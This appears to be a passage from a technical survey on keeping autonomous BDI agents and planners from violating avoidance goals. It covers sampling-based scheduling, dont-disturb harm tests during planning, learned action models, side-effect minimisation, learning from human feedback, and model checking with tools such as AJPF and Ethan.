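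The search is the same as before, apart from the scoring. At the end of each simulation, the scheduler checks every goal against the trace and adds up the rewards and penalties. A run with 15 experiments and one fall into a hole scores minus infinity, so it ranks below a run with one experiment and no fall. The scheduler detects that a plan for one goal would violate another when the simulations that use the plan score badly, and it has no separate test for interference.

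### Reusing plans that ignore the constraint

The rover's movement plans don't account for holes. Each follows a shortest path, and if there is a hole on the path, the rover goes into it. The programmer doesn't have to fix this, because the avoidance condition restricts when the agent uses each plan. If the path from A to B crosses a hole, the rover may be able to go to C first and approach B from there, or return to base and start again.

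Without this division of labor, the programmer would have to write the constraint into the plans. Yao and colleagues point out that the library would need one movement plan that avoids holes, another that keeps the base in sight, and so on for every constraint someone might impose. In the disk example, the programmer can leave Delete in the library as it is, because the search will reject it while the disk holds the only copy of paper.tex and accept it once there is a copy on tape.

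A search over a fixed plan library can't find a detour that the library doesn't contain. If every plan for reaching a location crosses a hole, the location may look unreachable even though a single sidestep would avoid the hole.

The method also works for learned plans. Some of the rover's movement plans were policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. A learned policy has no list of steps or effects from which a tool could compute a summary. But a simulation needs only the policy's next action, so it can test a learned policy in the same way as a written plan.

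### The rover experiment of 2024

Yao and colleagues tested the method on a 21-by-21 grid with ten randomly placed holes. The rover started at a base in the center with a battery of 50 units, and every action except recharging used one unit. It had to recharge at some point, never let the battery run empty, and carry out between 8 and 15 soil experiments. It also had to return to base at some point after each experiment, though one return could count for several. The reward was one point per experiment, or minus infinity if the rover entered a hole or ran out of power.

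The rover needs both battery goals. If it only had to keep some charge, it could stop forever with one unit left. It could also plan to recharge too late if its only goal were to recharge at some point.

The scheduler ran 100 iterations for each decision, with ten simulations per iteration. It switched between intentions only when the next step was a subgoal, because a rover that alternated single moves toward two places would reach neither. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs.

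| Experiments requested | Average reward | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 | 100% |
| 12 | 11.9 | 99% |
| 13 | 12.75 | 98% |
| 14 | 13.6 | 97% |
| 15 | 14.5 | 97% |

These averages also show that the rover never violated an avoidance goal in any of the 400 runs, because a single fall or empty battery would have made the average minus infinity. The rover was unlikely to miss the holes by chance. They covered about 2% of the grid, so a path through ten cells would hit one roughly a fifth of the time, and a rover that ignored them would rarely complete 15 trips.

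The scheduler may not have caused the missing experiments, because with more locations, some of the random grids may have had no solution that completed everything on one recharge. Yao and colleagues didn't compute the best possible result or compare the method with another scheduler, so it is unclear how much a better search could have improved the results.

With 15 intentions, a decision took about 50 milliseconds on a 1.4 GHz laptop-class processor. That is fast enough for a rover choosing its next destination, though a program controlling a motor might need an answer sooner.

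### What sampling cannot guarantee

If the action model is correct and actions always have their expected effects, one simulation without a violation proves that a safe continuation exists. It therefore makes sense to score a node by its best simulation. The agent chooses its own actions, so it can follow a safe continuation even if most random ones end in a hole.

But the agent commits only to the first step. It then samples again, and the new search might not find the safe continuation that justified the step. A designer could reduce this risk by storing the best complete run and following it whenever a new search finds nothing better.

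The search can also miss every safe continuation. If only one in a thousand random continuations is safe, the scheduler's 1,000 simulations per decision would all be unsafe about 37% of the time, assuming they were independent. In practice, the search concentrates on promising branches, which helps if runs that stay safe for longer score better. With a penalty of minus infinity they often don't, since a run that falls into a hole on its last move scores the same as one that falls in on its first.

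For the same reason, sampling can show that a conflict is avoidable, but it can't show that a conflict exists at the goal level. Showing that requires an exhaustive search, such as the model checking described in a later section.

The published algorithm also returns a step on every cycle and cannot choose to do nothing. If Delete is the only plan for freeing the disk, every simulation eventually deletes the file and every branch scores minus infinity, but the search still returns one. The rover left some experiments undone without violating anything, so its software must have had some way to stop. An agent with irreversible avoidance goals needs an explicit rule for when to stop, such as taking no further step unless at least one simulation was safe.

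Scoring by the best simulation becomes dangerous when outcomes depend on chance. If a bridge collapses nine times out of ten, the agent may well get across in one of ten simulations, and the node receives that simulation's score. Yao and colleagues assume deterministic actions and say that the method extends easily to others, but the extension would have to score the agent's choices and chance outcomes differently. The best result is right for choices, but chance outcomes require the average, or the worst result if the avoidance goal is a hard constraint.

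Finally, 400 runs without a violation are good evidence that violations are rare in this setting, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. For runs with 15 experiments, of which there were 50, it could be as high as about 6%. Such rates might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally runs out of battery, but not for an agent that deletes files thousands of times a day.

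### Computing a strategy that always works

*Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that provides a guarantee instead of relying on sampling. An action can have several possible outcomes, and the agent can see which one occurred. The agent keeps a prioritized list of temporal goals and a strategy, which is a rule that chooses each action based on the states so far. The strategy must achieve every goal on the list whatever the environment does.

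When someone gives the agent a new goal, the program checks whether any strategy achieves it together with all higher-priority goals. If none does, the agent rejects the new goal. Otherwise, the program goes through the lower-priority goals in order and keeps each one that is still achievable alongside those it has already kept. It may therefore drop the third goal on the list and keep the fourth.

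Suppose the safety of paper.tex has the highest priority, and the agent can delete files but cannot copy or compress them. The agent would reject the disk-space goal before acting, which is correct because the two goals conflict. It would also reject a plan that is safe only if the tape drive works, whereas a search that scores each plan by its best simulated outcome would accept it.

The guarantee lasts only until the strategy has achieved the current goals. Avoidance goals still apply to the next strategy, but by then the agent may be unable to achieve anything else safely. For example, a rover could complete its last experiment with one unit of power left. The simulations by Yao and colleagues have the same limit because they stop once the agent has achieved its goals, so it matters that each of the rover's experiments includes a return to base.

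The guarantee also takes far more computation. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the world's description and doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. De Giacomo and colleagues tested two implementations on a driver who travels among five to ten locations and may get a flat tire on any trip. At each step, the agent took one action and received another goal, which was to visit the locations in a long fixed sequence. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, the better implementation accepted 27 of 30 goals with five locations but 12 of 30 with ten. Adding a goal took between 2 and 52 seconds on average, depending on the number of locations and the new goal's priority.

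These times aren't directly comparable with the rover's 50 milliseconds, because the tasks and goals were different. Memory was the main obstacle, since both implementations build a representation of the whole game between the agent and its environment before choosing a strategy. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest comparing these implementations with methods that search forward from the current state, which may be faster when there are many possible states.

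## Testing each action for harm while a plan is built

A planner that builds a plan one action at a time can test each action for harm before adding it, so the agent doesn't have to discover the harm halfway through carrying out the plan.

Many planners run a similar test to keep their own plans working. A partial-order planner works backward from the goal and fixes the order of two actions only when the plan requires it. When it adds one action to supply a condition that another action needs, it records a causal link, which consists of the two actions and the condition. Any other action that could run between the two and make the condition false is a threat. The planner then moves the threatening action before or after both linked actions, or chooses a different action.

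Causal links, like the dependency links in a goal-plan tree, don't protect a file that nothing later in the plan needs. Weld and Etzioni extended threat detection to conditions that apply to the whole plan. They considered having the agent prove in a temporal logic that each action was harmless, but judged this computationally intractable.

### The violation function

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each dont-disturb constraint C. Such a constraint protects whatever satisfied C at the start. The function violation(E, C) returns *false* if the effect can't break the constraint, *true* if it always does, and otherwise the condition under which it does.

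| Effect E | Constraint C | violation(E, C) |
|---|---|---|
| paper.tex is compressed | paper.tex is on tape or on the disk | false |
| paper.tex is not on the disk | paper.tex is on the disk | true |
| paper.tex is not on the disk | paper.tex is on tape or on the disk | paper.tex is not on tape |

In the last row, the constraint holds if either of two alternatives is true. The effect makes one of them false, so the constraint fails exactly when the other is also false. Winikoff's test for interference missed this case.

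If the result is anything other than *false*, the planner has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow*: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action without further precautions.
2. *Confront*: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds the action and a subgoal of making that condition false beforehand. Suppose that deleting a file also erases its tape copy when a "sync" option is on. The planner can switch the option off first.
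3. *Evade*: if the function returned a condition, the planner adds the action and requires that the condition be false afterward.
4. *Refuse*: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

To evade, the planner uses regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it.

### Deleting a file that has no backup

Suppose the planner has no plan library, only separate actions for deleting, copying and compressing files. To get disk use below 90%, it first considers deleting paper.tex, and the violation function returns "paper.tex is not on tape".

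Disavowal fails because the file is on the disk at the start. Confrontation fails because the deletion removes the file unconditionally. Evasion requires the file to be on tape after the deletion. Deleting the disk copy doesn't affect the tape, so the file must be on tape beforehand. The planner makes this a subgoal and adds an action that copies paper.tex to tape, and this action passes the test.

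The planner produces Archive-then-delete without anyone having to write that plan. A check on a plan library could only have rejected Delete, but checking during planning repaired it. If the tape drive is broken, the planner can't achieve the subgoal, so it rejects the deletion and tries compression. If compression is also unavailable, there is no safe plan and the disk stays full.

The rule for disavowal is too permissive as written. Suppose the plan also has to wipe the tape, for some other goal, after deleting the disk copy. The effect of wiping is "paper.tex is not on tape", which was true in the initial state, so the planner can disavow it and destroy the last copy. The rule works for a constraint with a single condition, but if the constraint has alternatives, the planner should check whether the whole constraint was already false at the start.

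### What the test costs

The test takes time on the order of e × c, where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the number of conditions in the constraint. An action with four effects and a constraint with two conditions need about eight comparisons. One constraint can cover a thousand files, because its variable f stands for any of them. If the planner has not yet decided which file an action will delete, the function may return a stricter condition than necessary, so the planner stays safe but may overlook a good plan. Weld and Etzioni believe that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

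The test's effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search. But if the short plans are all harmful, the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop.

For restore constraints, which apply only to the final state, the planner first finds a safe plan and then runs the same test on each of its actions to find what needs cleaning up. For the old mail files, it adds a step that compresses them again after the search. Cleanup can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests the added actions too. This procedure can fail if the first phase chooses an action whose mess can't be undone, even though another action would have avoided it. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most actions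 in software and kitchens are reversible.

### Turning constraints into preconditions

The original test has to be built into the planner. A more recent approach rewrites the actions instead, so that an ordinary planner can't use them harmfully. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) does this for several kinds of temporal constraint, including "always φ". One of its two methods regresses φ through each action and adds the result to the action's preconditions.

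To regress φ through action a, the program replaces every fact f in φ with

Γ(f) or (f and not Γ(not-f)),

where Γ(f) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ(not-f) is the condition under which a makes f false. In other words, f is true afterward if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action doesn't make it false.

Let φ be "paper.tex is on tape or on the disk", and let the action be deleting file g from the disk. The action never affects the tape, and it removes paper.tex from the disk only if g is paper.tex. The new precondition is therefore "paper.tex is on tape, or it is on the disk and g is a different file". To delete paper.tex, a planner now has to archive it first, just as it has to meet any other precondition.

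Older compilers wrote out a separate version of each action for every combination of objects. In one example from the paper, an action that picks up a tower of two blocks would need 9,900 versions for 100 blocks. Mantenoglou and colleagues keep the variables, as in the precondition above. On domains from the latest International Planning Competition, their methods produced problem descriptions orders of magnitude smaller than the older compilers did, and planning with these smaller descriptions remained competitive.

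Unlike a planner using dont-disturb, though, the compiler declares the problem unsolvable if an "always" constraint is already false at the start.

### The assumptions behind the test

Weld and Etzioni's guarantee depends on four assumptions, and if any of them is wrong, the agent can lose a file while following a plan that passed every test.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly | the agent believes paper.tex is on tape, but the tape holds an old draft |
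| nobody else changes anything | another program overwrites the tape before the deletion |
| every action has its expected effects | the copying fails without an error message |
| each action's description lists all its effects | copying paper.tex overwrites another file on the tape |

In the first three cases, the agent could reduce the risk by reading the tape back just before it deletes the disk copy, but in the last case it has no reason to do so.

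Suppose the tape can hold only one file, and it currently holds the only copy of thesis.tex. Copying paper.tex to the tape would destroy thesis.tex. If the action model lists this effect, the violation function returns the condition "thesis.tex is not on the disk". This condition is true, so the planner must either put thesis.tex back on the disk first or reject the copy action and choose Compress. But if the only listed effect is "paper.tex is on tape", the function returns *false*. The planner then adds the copy action to avoid losing paper.tex, and the action destroys thesis.tex.

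The constraint covered thesis.tex, but the test missed the violation because it checks only the effects listed for each action, and the predicted state still includes thesis.tex on the tape. The summaries and simulations in earlier sections have the same weakness because they rely on the same action model, and a larger search using that model would miss the violation too.

Designers can't list every effect in advance. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give three reasons in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*: harmful effects are hard to foresee, people use systems in settings the designers didn't test, and users differ in which effects they mind. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the product reached Asia.

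### Models that a program learns from data

A designer can have a program learn an action model from observations instead of writing one by hand. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this could make harm more likely, because the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains. They distinguish a model that lacks the vocabulary for an effect from one that has the vocabulary but gets the effects wrong. In the first case, if the model can't represent what is on the tape, nobody can directly state the goal of keeping thesis.tex there. In the second, someone can state the goal, but the planner may still produce a plan that violates it.

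A learned model could also be better than a handwritten one, because people who write models tend to include only what the task needs, while a general-purpose learned model might represent many other effects. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn models that include more effects than a particular goal requires.

*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compared learned action descriptions with the originals on small problems in domains such as Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi. Even when the program received only the names of the actions, without the objects involved, its descriptions had the right number of effects in 469 of 470 cases. But the comparison can't reveal effects that the originals leave out.

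*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) deals with a gap closer to the tape example. An action's parameters are the objects it names, and "copy paper.tex to tape" doesn't name thesis.tex. The paper's representation allows effects on objects outside the parameters, such as "every other file on the tape disappears". However, the agent receives the vocabulary in advance, so the method can correct wrong effects but can't add missing terms. The agent also learns by acting, so it would have to lose a file to observe this effect.

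Language models can predict effects without a formal action model, but they make similar mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025) found that when an action affected several objects at once, models sometimes updated only some of them. The best model it tested, DeepSeek-V3, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so this error is probably rarer now.

### Avoiding changes that nobody ruled out

Sometimes the action model predicts the harm, but nobody has given the agent a goal of avoiding it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, call any change that the goal didn't specify a side effect, even if the plan needed it. A later section uses the term more narrowly. They tested three things a planner could minimize:

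- the number of facts that end up different from the start, apart from those in the goal;
- the number of other agents' plans that no longer work;
- the number of other agents' goals that become unachievable.

In one example, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil into every cell it touches. Animals can't enter those cells, so the direct route keeps a beaver and a raccoon from all three of their possible goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a better plan blocks only one of the goals.

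An ordinary planner that minimizes cost can solve these problems if the designer adds bookkeeping actions. To count changed facts, for example, the planner must check off every fact after it reaches the goal. Only changed facts add to the plan's cost, at one point each, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest facts. To protect other agents' goals, the planner saves the final state, finds a plan for another agent from there, and restores the saved state before trying the next goal. Each goal it leaves unachieved adds to the plan's cost.

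The experiments used ten distinct problems from four domains. The table shows their total results, with a dash where the paper doesn't report a number.

| What the planner minimized | Unrequested changes | Others' plans broken (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| broken plans | – | 11 | – |
| blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

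Changing fewer facts helped other agents only a little. In one problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The disk example shows why. Delete and Compress each make one unrequested change, while Archive-then-delete makes two because it also puts a file on the tape. If Compress is unavailable, a planner that minimizes changes deletes the only copy.

Protecting other agents' goals works better here. If the designer lists "read paper.tex" as something the owner may want to do later, Delete makes that goal unachievable, but Archive-then-delete does not, because the owner can still read the file from tape. This only works if someone thinks to list the goal. The planner also checks only what others could do immediately after its plan, not whether they could achieve a longer series of goals, and it assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime.

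This protection also takes far more computation. Ordinary planning took half a second at most, while protecting others' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus time to set up the problem. Irrelevant objects slowed the planner too. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one problem, the time needed to minimize changed facts rose from 7 seconds to 164.

### Learning from people which actions do harm

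If the model doesn't predict the harm, the agent needs another source of information. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that learns from feedback. The agent pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid as quickly as possible, and its model omits the fact that a box dirties a rug. The penalty is 5 for pushing the box over surfaces where the harm is mild and 10 where it is severe. The agent collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty for actions the agent hasn't asked about, and then makes a new plan.

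The study simulated several kinds of feedback on this task and on a driving task in which the car could splash pedestrians. The results below are for problems where the agent could avoid the harm.

| Feedback | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exact penalties | rates randomly chosen actions | much less harm after 500 answers |
| strict approval | rejects every harmful action | much less harm after 500 answers |
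| lenient approval | rejects only severely harmful actions | the agent learns nothing about mild harm |
| corrections | watches and substitutes a better action | needed few samples |
| demonstrations | performs the whole task | harm did not always fall, even with more demonstrations |

Demonstrations do poorly because the agent learns nothing about situations the person never enters and treats every difference from the person's behavior as harmful. Corrections are efficient, but someone has to watch the agent constantly. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose both the kind of feedback and the situations to ask about, concentrating on groups of situations where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. Tests in four simulated domains, which assumed that people always answer accurately, supported the claim that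 this method needs fewer samples.

The 2022 method puts the task first and reduces harm only within a limit called the slack, which is how much worse the agent may do at its task. To calculate the slack needed, a program removes every action known to be harmful, plans again and compares the costs of the two plans. Avoiding the harm typically raised the plan's cost by no more than 15%. Weld and Etzioni put avoiding harm ahead of the task. Because the 2022 method reverses that order, Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict it to harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical. For an irreplaceable file, approval is the safest kind of feedback because a person can reject a deletion before it happens.

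Feedback also can't make up for a feature missing from an agent's description of the world. When the researchers removed surface type from the box-pushing agent's description, the agent could no longer distinguish pushing a box over a rug from pushing it over a bare floor. The same action then received a penalty only sometimes, and the agent did worse at avoiding harm.

In that case, a person can change the surroundings instead of the agent. In the same study, a simulated helper watched the box-pushing agent and chose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After at most five sample runs, it found a change that prevented the harm without altering the agent's route. The equivalent for the disk is an automatic backup that the agent can't modify. Delete would then be harmless, even if the agent's action model didn't include backups.

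## Checking an agent program by model checking

The tests in the previous section examine a plan while a planner is building it. The designer of a BDI program also needs to know whether any run of the finished program could bring about the state it must avoid. Model checking checks this by searching every state that a model of the program can reach. Unlike the sampling search described earlier, it can prove that no violation exists, but the proof covers only the model.

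### Turning a program into a graph

Each state in the model fully describes the agent's beliefs, goals and partly executed plans at one moment, along with the relevant facts about its surroundings. Every possible next step leads to another state. If the agent could choose either of two plans, or an action could turn out in two ways, the state has two successors. The states and steps form a graph, and each run of the program is a path through it.

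To check *G not-x*, the model checker starts from the initial state and generates its successors, then their successors, skipping any state it has already visited. If it reaches a state in which x is true, it returns the path to that state as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states, x can't become true in the model. Because the checker skips repeated states, it can handle a program that loops forever, as long as the program has finitely many states.

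Breaking a property such as "a delivery follows every request" takes a sequence of states rather than a single one. To check such a property, the checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break it, and runs the program and the automaton side by side, which produces a combined graph. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that the program violates the property if some path through this graph leads to an accepting state. On a run that never ends, the path has to keep returning to one. The checker can build the graph as it searches, so it may find a violation before most of the graph is built.

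The disk example with its three original plans has five states.

| State | How the agent gets there | Disk use below 90%? | paper.tex on disk? | paper.tex on tape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | start | no | yes | no |
| s1 | Delete | yes | no | no |
| s2 | first step of Archive-then-delete | no | yes | yes |
| s3 | second step of Archive-then-delete | yes | no | yes |
| s4 | Compress | yes | yes, compressed | no |

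The file is lost in s1, so the counterexample is s0, s1. Each state includes the agent's internal data, so the designer can also see why the agent took this step. The event was the new disk-space goal, and the agent selected Delete because its belief that the disk held a large file satisfied that plan's context.

### When the agent wrongly believes there is a backup

Suppose the designer responds by removing every plan except Archive-then-delete. As soon as the copy command finishes, the agent adds the belief that paper.tex is on tape, but copying sometimes fails without an error message. The model now has to record what the agent believes separately from what is true.

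| State | How the agent gets there | On disk? | On tape? | Agent believes it is on tape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | start | yes | no | no |
| t1 | copying works | yes | yes | yes |
| t2 | deletion after t1 | no | yes | yes |
| t3 | copying fails silently | yes | no | yes |
| t4 | deletion after t3 | no | no | yes |

The designer can check two different properties:

- *G (paper.tex is on tape or on the disk)* is about the world. It is false, and the counterexample is t0, t3, t4.
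- *G (if the agent has just deleted paper.tex, it believes the file is on tape)* is about the agent's beliefs and choices. It is true.

The agent never chooses a deletion it considers harmful, but it can still lose the file. The agent needs better information, such as the result of reading the tape back. Changing how it selects plans wouldn't help.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, recommend checking the agent's beliefs and choices. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with the real world, and that the assumptions in a detailed model of the world are hidden in code that users never read. It is also often more useful to know whether the program decides as a human operator would, given the same information. They therefore replace the property "always not-x" with "the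 agent always believes not-x".

They also describe this property as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a weaker requirement. An agent with no opinion about x believes neither x nor not-x. If the disk agent has no beliefs about the tape, it can run Delete without ever concluding that the file is lost. This agent would satisfy the weaker property, but checking the stronger one would expose the problem.

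Adding assumptions can turn a result about beliefs into one about the world. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. They verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. They then assumed that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still, and used a logic prover to derive that the robot finds the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. For the disk agent, the designer would have to assume that there is a tape copy whenever the agent believes there is one.

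### Translating the program or running it

Model checkers for agent programs differ mainly in how they obtain the graph. According to Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, the first significant method translated programs in a variant of AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, into Promela, the input language of the general-purpose model checker SPIN. They object that SPIN then checks an abstract version of the program instead of the one that will run, and that the translation is hard to understand. A mistake in the translation could hide a violation.

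AJPF, the model checker in the MCAPL framework, avoids this by running the real agent program. It is based on Java Pathfinder, which can execute a Java program along every possible path by following one branch to its end, then backing up and trying the next. AJPF uses Java Pathfinder to run a BDI interpreter, which in turn runs the agent program. AJPF's property language has operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and last action, and for what is true in its environment, so a designer can state both of the properties above.

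Running the real program takes much longer, because each step of the agent involves many steps of Java. Yang and Holvoet cite a comparison in which SPIN took 65 seconds to check a property and AJPF took nine hours.

Later tools generate the graph from the agent program and pass it to a faster checker.

| Method | What produces the graph | What searches it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translation | a translator to Promela | SPIN |
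| AJPF | the running program | AJPF |
| AJPF with export | the running program | SPIN or PRISM |
| vGOAL | the rules of the language's own interpreter | NuSMV or Storm |
| CAN | a translation into bigraphs | PRISM |

vGOAL is a language for specifying an agent's decisions, and Yang and Holvoet prove that the graph their tool generates behaves in the same way as the specification. CAN is a language that contains the main features of BDI programming. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, express its rules as operations on bigraphs, a kind of mathematical diagram. They checked a drone that has three plans for retrieving an object and two for dealing with a faulty sensor or engine. The graph had only 44 states, although building it involved many intermediate states that don't appear in the final version.

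PRISM and Storm can also calculate probabilities. If copying to tape fails silently once in a thousand times, a designer could learn that the chance of losing the file is 0.1%, not just that a loss is possible. However, the vGOAL translator also assigns probabilities to the agent's choices. If the agent can take either of two actions and neither has a stated probability, each gets a probability of one half. The calculated chance of harm is then an average over the agent's options, and the worst option may be much more dangerous. The designer can avoid relying on this average by requiring safety with probability one.

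### What an agent can ensure with its plans

An earlier section used BDI-ATLES, a logic by Yadav and Sardina, to check whether an agent can avoid x using the plans it has. The logic can also express whether the agent avoids x whichever of those plans it selects. A formula specifies a group of agents that work together to make a condition true. If the disk agent is in the group, the formula is true when some choice among its plans makes the condition true. If the agent is outside the group but the formula still specifies its plans and goals, every choice must make the condition true.

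BDI-ATLES allows only plans with a single action, so this example leaves out Archive-then-delete.

| Plans for the disk-space goal | Can the agent avoid losing the file? | Does it avoid this whatever it chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Compress | yes | yes |
| Compress, Delete | yes | no |
| Delete | no | no |

The second row shows interference at the plan level, and the third shows a goal-level conflict for this library. If the interpreter takes the first plan that fits, the designer needs a "yes" in the last column.

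The agent in the third row can't avoid deleting the file because BDI-ATLES requires it to run a plan whenever one applies and lets it do nothing only when no plan applies. This creates an exception to the paper's theorem that giving an agent more plans never reduces what it can ensure. An agent with no plans does nothing, so the file is kept, but if we give it the Delete plan, it has to delete the file.

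To check *G not-x*, the algorithm starts with all states in which x is false. It removes any state from which the agent can't force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. It considers only the actions that the agent's applicable plans recommend. It also has to record which achievement goals remain, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of goals and agents.

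For reactive maintenance goals, model checking takes time only polynomial in the size of the model. A designer could use it to check whether a robot that refuels only after its tank falls below a threshold ever runs out of fuel, and so whether a reactive goal is enough to protect an avoidance goal. But the logic doesn't cover proactive maintenance goals. It also assumes that every agent can see the whole state, so it can't represent the disk agent's false belief about the tape.

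### Verifying a satellite controller

Dennis and colleagues also used AJPF to check a program that controls satellites in low Earth orbit. The satellites move into formation, and each can switch to a second fuel line if the first breaks. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware faults, and on physical test satellites, which they could push off course.

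The researchers checked only the part of the program that makes decisions. They replaced the agent's surroundings with a random selection of possible inputs each time it acted, and AJPF explored every selection. The results therefore don't depend on a model of the satellite's motion. The table shows some of these results, and the property checked differs from row to row.

| Situation | States | Time |
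|---|---|---|
| one satellite, no thruster faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| one satellite, faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| one satellite, faults in three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The time depends on the number of states and on how much reasoning the agent does in each one, so the leader's program took longer per state.

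The check led the researchers to add plans that earlier testing hadn't shown to be necessary. These plans covered cases where information changed quickly, such as when a thruster broke after the satellite had already abandoned its maneuver, or when a fault was reported again just after the agent had fixed it. This is good evidence, though from a single program, that model checking can find errors that careful testing misses.

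### How the results depend on the environment model

Random inputs can include combinations that never occur. When Dennis and colleagues checked a car's cruise control, the inputs included a driver braking and accelerating at once. A violation that occurs only with such an input may be a false alarm, although a broken sensor could report that combination.

Omitting a possible input is more dangerous, because the checker may then report that an unsafe program is safe. If the designer of the disk agent assumes that copying always works, states t3 and t4 disappear from the graph, and the checker reports that the file is always safe. Some of the satellite checks allowed faults in only one thruster, because the conditions for the other two would have made the automaton too large. The researchers also included only messages that the other satellites' programs could send, so the results don't cover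 corrupted messages or malicious senders. They list the inputs for each check, so readers can see what it omits.

The environment can also change after the check. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose an agent that compares the results of its actions with their descriptions. If an action keeps failing, perhaps because the hardware has worn out, the agent looks for a replacement or learns a new description, and a planner repairs the plans that used the action. The designer may then have to verify the changed program again, and Stringer and colleagues leave open when that would be unnecessary.

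### Verifying that an agent chooses the least harmful plan

An aircraft in an emergency can't stop, and it may have no harmless plan. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe Ethan, a BDI language for unmanned aircraft in this position. The agent normally uses plans its designers have checked in advance. When none of these is left, an external planner supplies new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate.

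Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation. The agent compares plans by the worst concern each would violate. If those concerns have the same rank, it compares how many concerns each plan violates at that rank, and then looks at the lower ranks. In one scenario, the brakes fail on a runway while another aircraft is crossing ahead.

| Option | What the aircraft might damage or hit | Ranks |
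|---|---|---|
| turn left | itself, runway lights | 1, 2 |
| turn right | itself, a person | 1, 3 |
| continue | an aircraft with people on board | 4 |

The agent turns left. Unlike a sum of penalties, this method never lets a large number of minor violations outweigh one serious violation.

In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on and may match the agent's attempts to avoid it. Any plan could fail, so AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. For each concern, Dennis and colleagues verified that whenever the chosen plan violates it, every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

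These properties don't test how the agent breaks ties. When the aircraft is low on fuel, it can land on an empty road, violating concerns of ranks 4 and 2, or in a field with power lines, violating ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agent chooses the road. But a faulty program that chose the field would satisfy properties of the same form, because both options violate a concern of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties can establish that the agent always chooses the best option.

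The result also concerns the agent's beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". If the planner failed to detect the person beside the runway, the agent might turn right without violating any verified property.

Like the sampling scheduler described earlier, an Ethan agent always selects something to do, so it would run Delete if it had no other plan. To prevent this, the designer would have to include a plan that does nothing and rank a full disk as less serious than a lost file.

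### Checking whether the rules themselves are right

A program can follow its rules correctly even when the rules are wrong. The code that the Ethan paper prints for the brake failure reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to a collision with the crewed one. This is probably a mistake in the printed listing, since the paper says the agent turns left. But a program with those ranks would drive straight into the other aircraft, and a model checker would find nothing wrong if the properties were generated from the same ranks. To catch the error, the designer would need a property written independently of the program, such as "the aircraft never continues if it can turn left".

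In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore recommend two kinds of check. One tests whether the program follows its rules. For example, they tested a robot that protects people from hazards according to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The checker tried every way that two or three tasks could compare under each law. It confirmed that the robot put itself at risk only when every alternative would have harmed a person or disobeyed an order.

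The other kind of check uses situations in which people agree on the right answer. An unmanned aircraft had to make an emergency landing, and any combination of four sites could be available: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field containing people. The researchers checked, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

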